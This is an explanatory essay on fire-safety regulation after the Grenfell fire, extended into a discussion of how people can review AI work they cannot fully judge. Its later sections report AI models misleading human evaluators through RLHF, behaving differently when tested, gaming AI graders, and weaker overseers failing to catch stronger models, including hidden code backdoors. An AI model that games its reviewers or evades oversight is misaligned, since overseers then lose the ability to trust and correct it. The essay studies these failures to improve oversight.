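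Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building control departments, issued certificates for both foams. In its 2009 certificate for K15, it wrongly stated that the foam could be considered a material of limited combustibility. The panel found that LABC had not examined the manufacturers' claims properly. The national body that accredits certifiers had also relied too much on the certifiers' candour.

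In a reply published by PBC Today, Kingspan acknowledged serious past failings in part of its British business but denied that they had caused the tragedy. It stressed that the panels, which it had not made, were the main reason the fire spread. Celotex said it had since improved its controls and marketing, and that independent tests after the fire had shown the wall described in its marketing met the safety criteria.

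A separate set of government tests bears on Kingspan's argument. In the summer of 2017 the BRE tested seven walls that combined three kinds of panel with three kinds of insulation:

| Panel core | Polyisocyanurate foam (like RS5000) | Phenolic foam (like K15) | Stone wool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | Failed, stopped after 9 minutes | Not tested | Failed, stopped after 7 minutes |
| Fire-retardant plastic | Failed, stopped after 25 minutes | Failed, stopped after 28 minutes | Passed |
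| Mostly mineral | Passed | Not tested | Passed |

When the cladding had a polyethylene core, the test wall failed even with insulation that could not burn, which supports Kingspan's claim about Grenfell. But when the cladding had a fire-retardant core, the wall passed with that insulation and failed with foam, so a manufacturer could not honestly promise that its foam was safe in tall buildings generally.

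Nobody tested Grenfell's wall before the fire. Celotex's successful test had used fibre-cement panels, which barely burn. Anyone who compared the test report with the drawings would have seen that the panels were different, even without knowing about the hidden boards.

### Desktop assessments

Large-scale tests are slow and expensive, and a developer may want a slightly different wall on every building. The Building Control Alliance's advice therefore let a qualified fire specialist study existing test results and state whether the proposed wall would have passed. The advice did not specify how similar the tested walls had to be to the proposed one.

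The government's seven results show how such reasoning can go wrong. Fire-retardant panels passed with stone wool, and mineral panels passed with polyisocyanurate foam, but fire-retardant panels failed with the foam. A specialist who knew only about the two passes could reasonably have expected the combination to pass, since both materials had been part of a successful wall. Those passes were misleading because each material had been paired with one that contributed little fuel.

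Desktop assessments also depended on the test data that manufacturers chose to release. Even a careful specialist who had Kingspan's 2005 result but not those of 2007 and 2008 would have been too optimistic about the wall's fire performance. The specialist's client was usually the developer, who wanted the wall approved. Similarly, the designer of the Miami footbridge paid for its own peer review.

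In 2016 the National House Building Council (NHBC), a large private building inspector, published a list of common types of wall with combustible materials that it would accept without a separate assessment. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that the NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how many tall buildings had combustible insulation that went against the guidance. Private inspectors in England competed for work, as New Zealand's certifiers did.

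The Grenfell refurbishment team did not commission a desktop assessment. In a draft fire strategy, the fire engineering firm Exova wrote that it expected the refurbishment to have no adverse effect on external fire spread and would confirm this in a later version, but it never produced one. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each thought that checking the fire safety of the wall was somebody else's job.

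### The council's check

The building control department of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea was responsible for checking the design. The inquiry found that the department had not properly examined the design or the choice of materials, and that it bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. The surveyor in charge had at times handled as many as 130 projects. The council certified the finished work in July 2016, but later admitted that it should not have done so and that it had not asked for full details of the cladding.

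The surveyor would have had difficulty discovering what Arconic and Celotex had concealed. But the specification named a plastic foam for a building 67 metres high, and the guidance required insulation in buildings that tall to be of limited combustibility. Even without knowing how fire moves through a wall cavity, a surveyor could have asked for proof of that classification or for a test of the whole wall, and neither existed. The council could have refused approval until the contractors changed the materials or paid for a test, which the wall would almost certainly have failed within minutes.

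Moore-Bick and colleagues found that many people in the industry had treated the guidance as a complete statement of the law. They recommended that each part of the guidance include a clear warning that following it does not guarantee compliance. This would make designers think about the whole wall, but also leave officials less certain when they could approve one.

### The ban on combustible cladding

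In December 2018 the government brought in a fixed rule. Most materials in the external walls of new residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up must now reach European class A1 or A2-s1,d0. The rule also covers hospitals, care homes and student housing, and the government extended it to hotels in 2022. One of the tests for class A2 burns a sample completely and measures the heat released, which must not exceed 3 megajoules per kilogram. Polyethylene releases about 45.

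For these buildings, the ban means designers can no longer rely on a large-scale test or a desktop assessment. A plan checker now needs only each material's classification, and an architect cannot argue that a combustible panel is safe in a particular arrangement. The government also restricted desktop assessments for buildings the ban does not cover.

Because the ban is a fixed rule, it has excluded some harmless designs. It originally covered external blinds and shutters, until the High Court struck out that part in 2019 because the government had not consulted the industry properly. It also stops architects from using structural timber in the outer walls of tall blocks of flats, even where a fire engineer could make a good case for it. However, it does not apply to a block whose top floor is 17.9 metres up, just below the threshold.

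The ban still relies on laboratories and on honest manufacturers. The Arconic panel got a good fire rating as a flat sheet, but builders installed it folded into a cassette. The heat limit makes it harder to exploit that difference, because folding a panel does not change how much fuel it contains. A company could still send the laboratory a panel with a different composition from the one it sells.

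### A regulator for tall buildings

The Building Safety Act 2022 changed who judges the aspects of a design that the ban does not settle, including escape routes, smoke control and structure. It created the Building Safety Regulator, which since October 2023 has been the only building control authority for "higher-risk" buildings in England, mainly residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Developers can no longer choose their own inspector for these buildings.

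The regulator controls three stages, called gateways. It comments on fire safety at the planning stage (gateway 1), must approve the detailed design before work starts (gateway 2), and checks the finished building before anyone moves in (gateway 3). For gateway 2 it assembles a team that can include fire engineers, structural engineers and building inspectors. The applicant must show how the design meets the performance requirements, which still leave a great deal to judgment.

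By law, a gateway 2 decision should take 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to more. According to Fire Safety Matters' *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026), however, the median approval in August 2025 took 43 weeks for the applications that a new Innovation Unit was taking over, and only 39 percent of those applications succeeded. For work to replace dangerous cladding and fix other faults on existing buildings, the figures in November 2025 were 44 weeks and 32 percent.

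The latest figures are much better. Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) covers the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Live cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 183 |
| Remediation of existing buildings | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks | 1,116 |

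The regulator made 403 decisions, including 21 on hospital work, and approved 92 percent. Its overall approval rate was 67 percent in the 12 weeks to 29 March. The 32-week figure for remediation includes old cases, but applications submitted in 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks. No category yet meets the legal time limits.

The approval rates overstate how often applications succeed, because they leave out those that the regulator rejected as invalid or that applicants withdrew. *BSR Update* (2026), from the roofing contractors' trade body NFRC, reports that the regulator made 323 decisions between 9 February and 1 May and approved 71 percent of them, or about 229. Another 298 applications were invalid or withdrawn. Counting those, about 37 percent of the applications that left the queue were approved. On the same basis, the 89 percent approval rate in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building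 control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026) falls to 61 percent, or 33 approvals out of 54.

A rising approval rate can mean that designs have improved, that applicants have learned what paperwork the regulator expects, or that assessors have become more lenient. The published figures do not show which explanation is right. Counts of the dangerous faults that assessors found and had corrected would help, but the regulator has so far promised to publish data only on investigations and enforcement.

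### Why approvals are slow

The regulator mostly blames the applications for delays. It reports that well-prepared ones move about 50 percent faster, and that applicants often take a long time to answer questions. In 11 of its 42 recent decisions at gateway 3, it sent the application back because it failed basic checks, such as whether it included the mandatory safety documents.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, officials from the Building Safety Regulator said they had begun with "a blank piece of paper" and had grown to nearly 400 people, including supporting staff. By March 2026 the headcount was approaching 500, up more than 40 percent since June 2025, according to a ministerial answer, *Building Safety Regulator* (Dixon, 2026). Developers added to the workload in September by submitting 64 applications for higher-risk buildings ahead of a new levy on development, compared with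 17 in July.

Critics point to the system's design. Complaints had peaked by June 2025, when a committee of peers began its inquiry, according to Parry's *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (2025). *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (The Construction Index, 2025) reports that the committee found the regulator's guidance not clear enough and recommended taking smaller works out of the process.

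Both accounts could explain the large number of invalid applications, since applicants fail in the same way whether they are careless or don't know what the regulator wants. The case for removing smaller works is easier to test. Internal refurbishment made up 54 percent of decisions in the latest 12-week period. At that pace, clearing the 1,116 live refurbishment cases would take about 61 weeks if no more arrived, and 470 new ones arrived in that period. Some will be rejected as invalid, but specialists who could be studying a new tower's smoke control are spending much of their time on work inside existing buildings.

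Delay also endangers residents, who have to live behind dangerous cladding while they wait for permission to remove it. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that the number of blocks being monitored for possible cladding work had risen 12 percent since January, to 4,697, though some of that rise may come from finding more unsafe buildings. Rejecting a weak proposal for new flats leaves nobody in danger, but taking 44 weeks over a cladding repair prolongs the hazard that led to the regulator's creation.

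### Plans for a single regulator

The inquiry's first recommendation was a single regulator for buildings, construction products and professions, to replace several bodies whose divided responsibilities had let problems go unaddressed. In July 2026 the government confirmed that it would create one from the Building Safety Regulator, which had become a separate public body in January. Legislation is due in spring 2027, according to NFRC (2026). Tresham (2026), a construction lawyer, expects the new regulator to start no earlier than 2028.

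The government also plans to spend less of the regulator's time on routine jobs. *UK Government announces next steps on building safety reform and remediation support* (Balalas, 2026) describes a simpler process for lower-risk work on existing tall buildings, which may let tradespeople certify their own work. Officials hope that software, including AI, will help them sort applications and check compliance. Clyde & Co's *The Single Construction Regulator* (2026) notes that the government, in its response, stresses human oversight and accountability for decisions that affect safety.

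Other buildings are still outside the regulator's control, and their developers can choose who inspects them. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) responds to a panel that considered whether to remove commercial interests from building control entirely. According to Tresham, the panel proposed larger independent bodies, with cases assigned by risk, competence and capacity instead of by the client's choice. The government agrees with the panel's principles but has not yet settled the policy.

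The government rejected the inquiry's recommendation that the new regulator test and certify products itself. NFRC reports that the reason was possible conflicts of interest, presumably because the regulator would be policing its own certificates. But there was also a conflict of interest in the Grenfell case, where manufacturers paid the laboratory and the certifiers. The inquiry also recommended that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history, including failures, and that certificates include the results that support them. Those measures would also work with private laboratories. Under a full-disclosure rule, Arconic would have had to show the BBA its 2005 cassette test, and Kingspan would have had to disclose its test failures in 2007 and 2008.

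## Reviewing AI work that experts cannot fully judge

England's building regulator hopes that AI will help it sort applications and check them for compliance. Similar software already checks plans for simpler buildings. After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, the California governor's office announced that the city and county would use a program from Archistar, an Australian company, to check house plans against local zoning and building codes. The program reads the drawings with image recognition and compares them with a set of coded rules.

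Prescriptive rules suit plan-checking software because it can compare a number on the drawing with the limit in the code. It cannot make that comparison for a requirement that a wall "adequately resist" fire, which sets no numerical limit.

A single accuracy figure for a plan-checking tool can mislead, because most items on most drawings comply. Suppose a set of plans contains 1,000 items, of which 20 break a rule. A program that passes everything is right 98 percent of the time and catches nothing. A program that flags 18 of the 20 faults and 60 compliant items is right only 93.8 percent of the time. It leaves the plan checker 78 items to examine and misses two faults. A city buying such a tool needs to know how many faults it misses and how many false alarms it raises. The city also needs staff to examine some of the items the program passes, or nobody will find the faults it missed.

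When software designs a structure instead of checking it, an engineer still has to seal the drawings. The Missouri court in the Hyatt case held engineers responsible for what they seal, whoever did the work, and that reasoning would presumably cover a machine's work. The engineer of California's five-storey buildings copied the steel a program suggested onto the drawings, and outside engineers exposed the mistake with a spreadsheet.

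### Helpers for the reviewer

That check worked because a simpler calculation could expose the error. Scalable oversight is for work where no person has such a check. Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early account of it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In ordinary reward modelling, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system then trains to score well with that model. The method fails when people can't tell good work from bad.

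Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling as an extension of reward modelling. Developers first use reward modelling to train helper systems on narrower jobs that people can judge. The helpers then assist people in evaluating a stronger system. One of the paper's examples is chip design. Nobody can tell by looking whether a new chip is good, but one helper could measure its speed, another could calculate how much heat it gives off, and another could search it for security flaws. A person weighs their findings and rates the chip, and developers use the rating to train the system that designed it. Helpers for harder jobs may need helpers of their own.

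The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This is often true in structural engineering, where a slab takes weeks to design and one of its connections takes ten minutes to check. The proposal also requires someone to divide the evaluation without leaving gaps. The reviewer of the Miami footbridge checked the truss members but not the joints between them. A team of helpers could divide a chip in the same way, with each reporting correctly on its own part and none checking how the parts connect.

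A supervisor who receives unfamiliar AI work has much the same choices as a building official. The supervisor can refuse anything outside a list of known forms, test the work against a written requirement, or send it to independent reviewers, who may use AI systems themselves.

### Allowing only known forms

England's ban on combustible cladding works as a list of permitted materials because a laboratory can measure how much heat a material releases, and everyone agrees that less is better. A similar list for AI might restrict developers to training methods with a record of producing safe systems. Schuett and colleagues doubt that anyone could yet write a good list for the most capable systems. They contrast a principle, that such systems "should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The rule is easier to enforce, but it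 can soon go out of date and encourages box-ticking.

Schuett and colleagues' preference for principles depends on seven assumptions. Three are that people understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices, so a detailed rulebook would be premature. Two are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information, so principles need close supervision. The other two are that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

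New Zealand's leaking houses are evidence against the idea that officials can judge a method they could not have prescribed, because the councils there could neither prescribe nor judge the methods used. Schuett and colleagues anticipate this problem and urge governments to build up regulators' capacity quickly. New Zealand instead moved the decisions to councils while much of its public expertise was disappearing.

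Lawmakers have since mostly chosen principles. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but largely lets developers choose their methods. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply, similar to an acceptable solution in a building code. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

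Under the Californian law, each company writes the standard it has to meet. San Francisco also lets a tower's engineer draft the design criteria, but the city must approve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute over this freedom at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, objected that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason while the science is still changing, and Schuett and colleagues give the same reason for principles. But an outside checker can do little with a standard the company may lower when it becomes hard to meet.

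### Proof where the requirement is exact

Formal verification can show beyond reasonable doubt that some AI work meets a written requirement. Somebody states in a precise mathematical language what must be true, and another person or an AI system writes a proof that a computer can check line by line. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the system try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. A reviewer has to trust the checker and read the mathematical statement, but can skip the proof.

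Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading this saves. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a version for the proof checker Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement it proves fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

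Software is a harder case because there is no centuries-old agreement on what a given program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with a company called Theorem on 123 widely shared software libraries. Programmers had been looking for faults in these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a small test program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction. Claude turned the tests into proofs that cover every input up to a size limit, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years.

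EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program will finish normally, without crashing or corrupting its memory. A library that turned every photograph upside down could still have such a proof, because the requirement is only about crashes. Code compiled for another type of processor is different code, so the proof does not automatically apply to it, much as a pass in England's large-scale fire test applied only to the wall tested.

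Kleppmann expects the hard part to become writing the specification, which states what the software must do. That is preferable to reading 13 million lines, because someone who knows what the software is for can argue about a one-page specification without being able to follow the proof.

### An unfamiliar connection

Physical structures don't allow proofs of this kind, but reviewers can still test whether an unfamiliar one meets a numerical requirement. Suppose an AI system designs a steel bracket to hang a floor beam from a column. The bracket branches like a root, a shape no engineer on the project has seen before. It will carry 150 kilonewtons, and the code's safety factor is 2, so it must not fail below 300 kilonewtons. The system reports a capacity of 420 kilonewtons, but the reviewers can't follow its reasoning.

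They begin by hand. The whole load has to pass through the narrowest part of the bracket, which contains 1,500 square millimetres of steel with a strength of 360 newtons per square millimetre:

upper limit = 1,500 × 360 = 540,000 newtons = 540 kilonewtons

For a lower limit, they ignore everything except two straight vertical branches of 250 square millimetres each:

lower limit = 2 × 250 × 360 = 180,000 newtons = 180 kilonewtons

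The lower limit holds as long as the steel can stretch enough, without snapping, for load to move into those two branches. If the upper limit had been below 300, the reviewers could have refused the bracket immediately. The limits they found allow the system's 420, but also a true figure below 300.

One reviewer then builds a computer model from the drawings, using different software and without looking at the system's analysis, and gets 380 kilonewtons. A workshop makes three brackets, and a laboratory loads them until they break, at 350, 365 and 310 kilonewtons. The reviewers use the weakest result to set the allowable load at 310 ÷ 2 = 155 kilonewtons, and approve the bracket because this is just above the 150 they need. The system's figure was about 23 percent above the average of the tests, which the reviewers should remember when they review its next design.

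Three laboratory tests do not cover fire, rust or years of repeated loading. The reviewers still have to list the conditions the bracket will meet, and leaving one out could be as serious as the omission of the joints in Miami. But they can devise a test for each condition they think of, and they never need to understand why the system chose that shape.

### A research plan

Suppose the same system proposes a research plan in which five people would spend six months studying how to detect when AI models deceive their users. The reviewers have to decide whether to fund this plan or another.

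| Check | Bracket | Research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Must not fail below 300 kilonewtons | Must be more worthwhile than the alternative |
| Limits by hand | Between 180 and 540 | No quantity to calculate |
| Independent model | 380 | A second opinion from a person or another AI system |
| Loading to failure | 350, 365 and 310 | Do the research, without learning how the rejected plan would have gone |

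Only the second opinion is available before the money is spent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how good such opinions are. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes per proposal.

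The experts often disagreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, the figure was 49 percent. Agreement rose to 68 percent only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues kept only the strong preferences where the two scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time. These are the clearest cases, so experts would agree less often on an ordinary pair.

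AI models did even worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the experts' choice in 60 percent of the pairs, and the weakest did so in about 41 percent. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

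Some of the reasons are ordinary biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' results on those 18 pairs improved by 17 points. A plan checker would make a similar mistake by confirming that a design matches the client's brief without checking whether it will stand up.

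AI models do much better when an answer can be checked. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent right, at under three dollars a problem. A supervisor who saw only the physics result might trust the model's opinion on a research plan without good reason.

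The proposal test has a serious limit. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. If models come to judge research better than people do, their scores on this test could stay the same or fall, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the models had improved.

Building officials who distrust a single reviewer can appoint a panel. If three reviewers each picked the better plan 77 percent of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would pick it 87 percent of the time. Three copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments would help much less.

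Another weakness of recursive schemes is that they rely on each helper to keep a somewhat stronger system in check. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten times as often. They estimated that across such a gap, even with a chain of intermediate overseers, oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which involved spotting a backdoor hidden in computer code. These are games, and real supervisors have other tools, but the debate result is the only one of the four that a building official could imagine accepting, and even there oversight would fail almost half the time.

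### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Early reviews of AI companies' safety claims share some of the problems of peer review in building. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards, a kind of redundancy, would probably limit the harm if it had. The report also includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Similarly, the designer of the Miami footbridge planned to have one of its own offices check the design until the state insisted on an outside firm.

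Anthropic also sought outside review from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, whereas reviewers of Californian towers can expect to examine the engineer's computer model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

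METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The situation resembles a structural connection that holds because its load is still light. The margin is real, but more capable models will use it up, and nobody has tested the connection's capacity.

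A later review had much better access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions freely, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't repeat most of its reasoning.

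Access to the private evidence did not settle the matter for the reviewers either. Much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Engineers who disagree about a bracket can test another one until it breaks, but here the two sides could look at the same data and still disagree about whether a threshold had been passed.

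Review has improved some of Anthropic's arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer can find such a gap without being able to judge whether the conclusion is true.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. An auditor would be in a similar position to the New Zealand officials who had to approve new kinds of wall.

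### A system that adapts to its reviewer

The main objection to borrowing from building control is that an AI system, unlike a building, can adapt to the people who check it. It may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a steel bracket breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is measuring. Training can also teach the system what its reviewers fail to notice.

The second problem comes from training. If a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of fault, work with that fault gets the same reward as sound work, and it is often easier to produce. Suppose a system submits 1,000 designs, 100 of them faulty, and the reviewer catches 90 of the faulty ones. Of the 910 designs approved, 10 are faulty, or about 1 percent. Now suppose training shifts the system towards the kind of fault the reviewer misses, so that all 100 faulty designs get through. The reviewer approves all 1,000, and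 10 percent are faulty. The error rate measured before this shift no longer applies, even though the reviewer has not changed.

Wen and colleagues (2024) observed something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used the standard method of training on human approval to teach models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The models became better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

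More recent signs point the same way. METR (2026) warned in a March review that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the evidence from alignment tests, and Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations. Cotra notes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but Baig and colleagues found a milder example in the proposal test. When they showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often worked out which techniques a particular researcher liked and predicted from that, without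 judging the proposals any better.

One reply is that building control has always dealt with applicants who adapt. The manufacturer of insulation used at Grenfell, for example, tried to pass a fire test by adding boards that were not mentioned in the test report. On this view, an AI system that produces work for review is more like a manufacturer with a product to sell than like a beam, so the remedies for dishonest manufacturers, such as full disclosure of failed tests and samples chosen by the laboratory, also apply to AI. The reply is sound but not very reassuring, because English building control failed to stop dishonest manufacturers for more than a decade.

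Some checks leave an AI system little to adapt to. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however persuasive the text around them. A laboratory can take a bracket at random from the production line and test whether it carries 300 kilonewtons. An AI system can still exploit gaps in the specification or the list of tests, but these give it less room than a tired reviewer's judgment does. Supervisors therefore benefit from turning as much of a task as they can into parts with exact requirements, even if the task as a whole has none. For the research plan, they could at least check the cited results, rerun the pilot experiment and recalculate the budget.

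Where a review still depends on judgement, reviewers can keep their verdicts out of training. If a developer trains a system to please its reviewers, they no longer provide an independent check, however skilled they are. Los Angeles similarly protects its panels by routing their contact with designers through city staff. Companies can also monitor models in daily use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. Anthropic's report describes restricted environments, filters that block some actions, and monitors that review past activity. METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the public version left out.

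The analogy fails in other ways too. The weight of a crowd on a walkway hardly changes over time, so engineers can set the load decades ahead, but Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk from AI over even a few months. One AI model may also do the same kind of work in thousands of places at once. A weakness that reviewers miss would then be more like New Zealand's untreated timber than a single bad connection in Kansas City, and slow feedback would let it spread in the same way.

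Keeping tests secret helps only until a developer trains a model on them, deliberately or not, so reviewers need a steady supply of new ones. A laboratory can make another bracket in a day or two, but labeling new pairs of research plans would take experienced researchers hours of reading and argument, and they would still disagree on most pairs.
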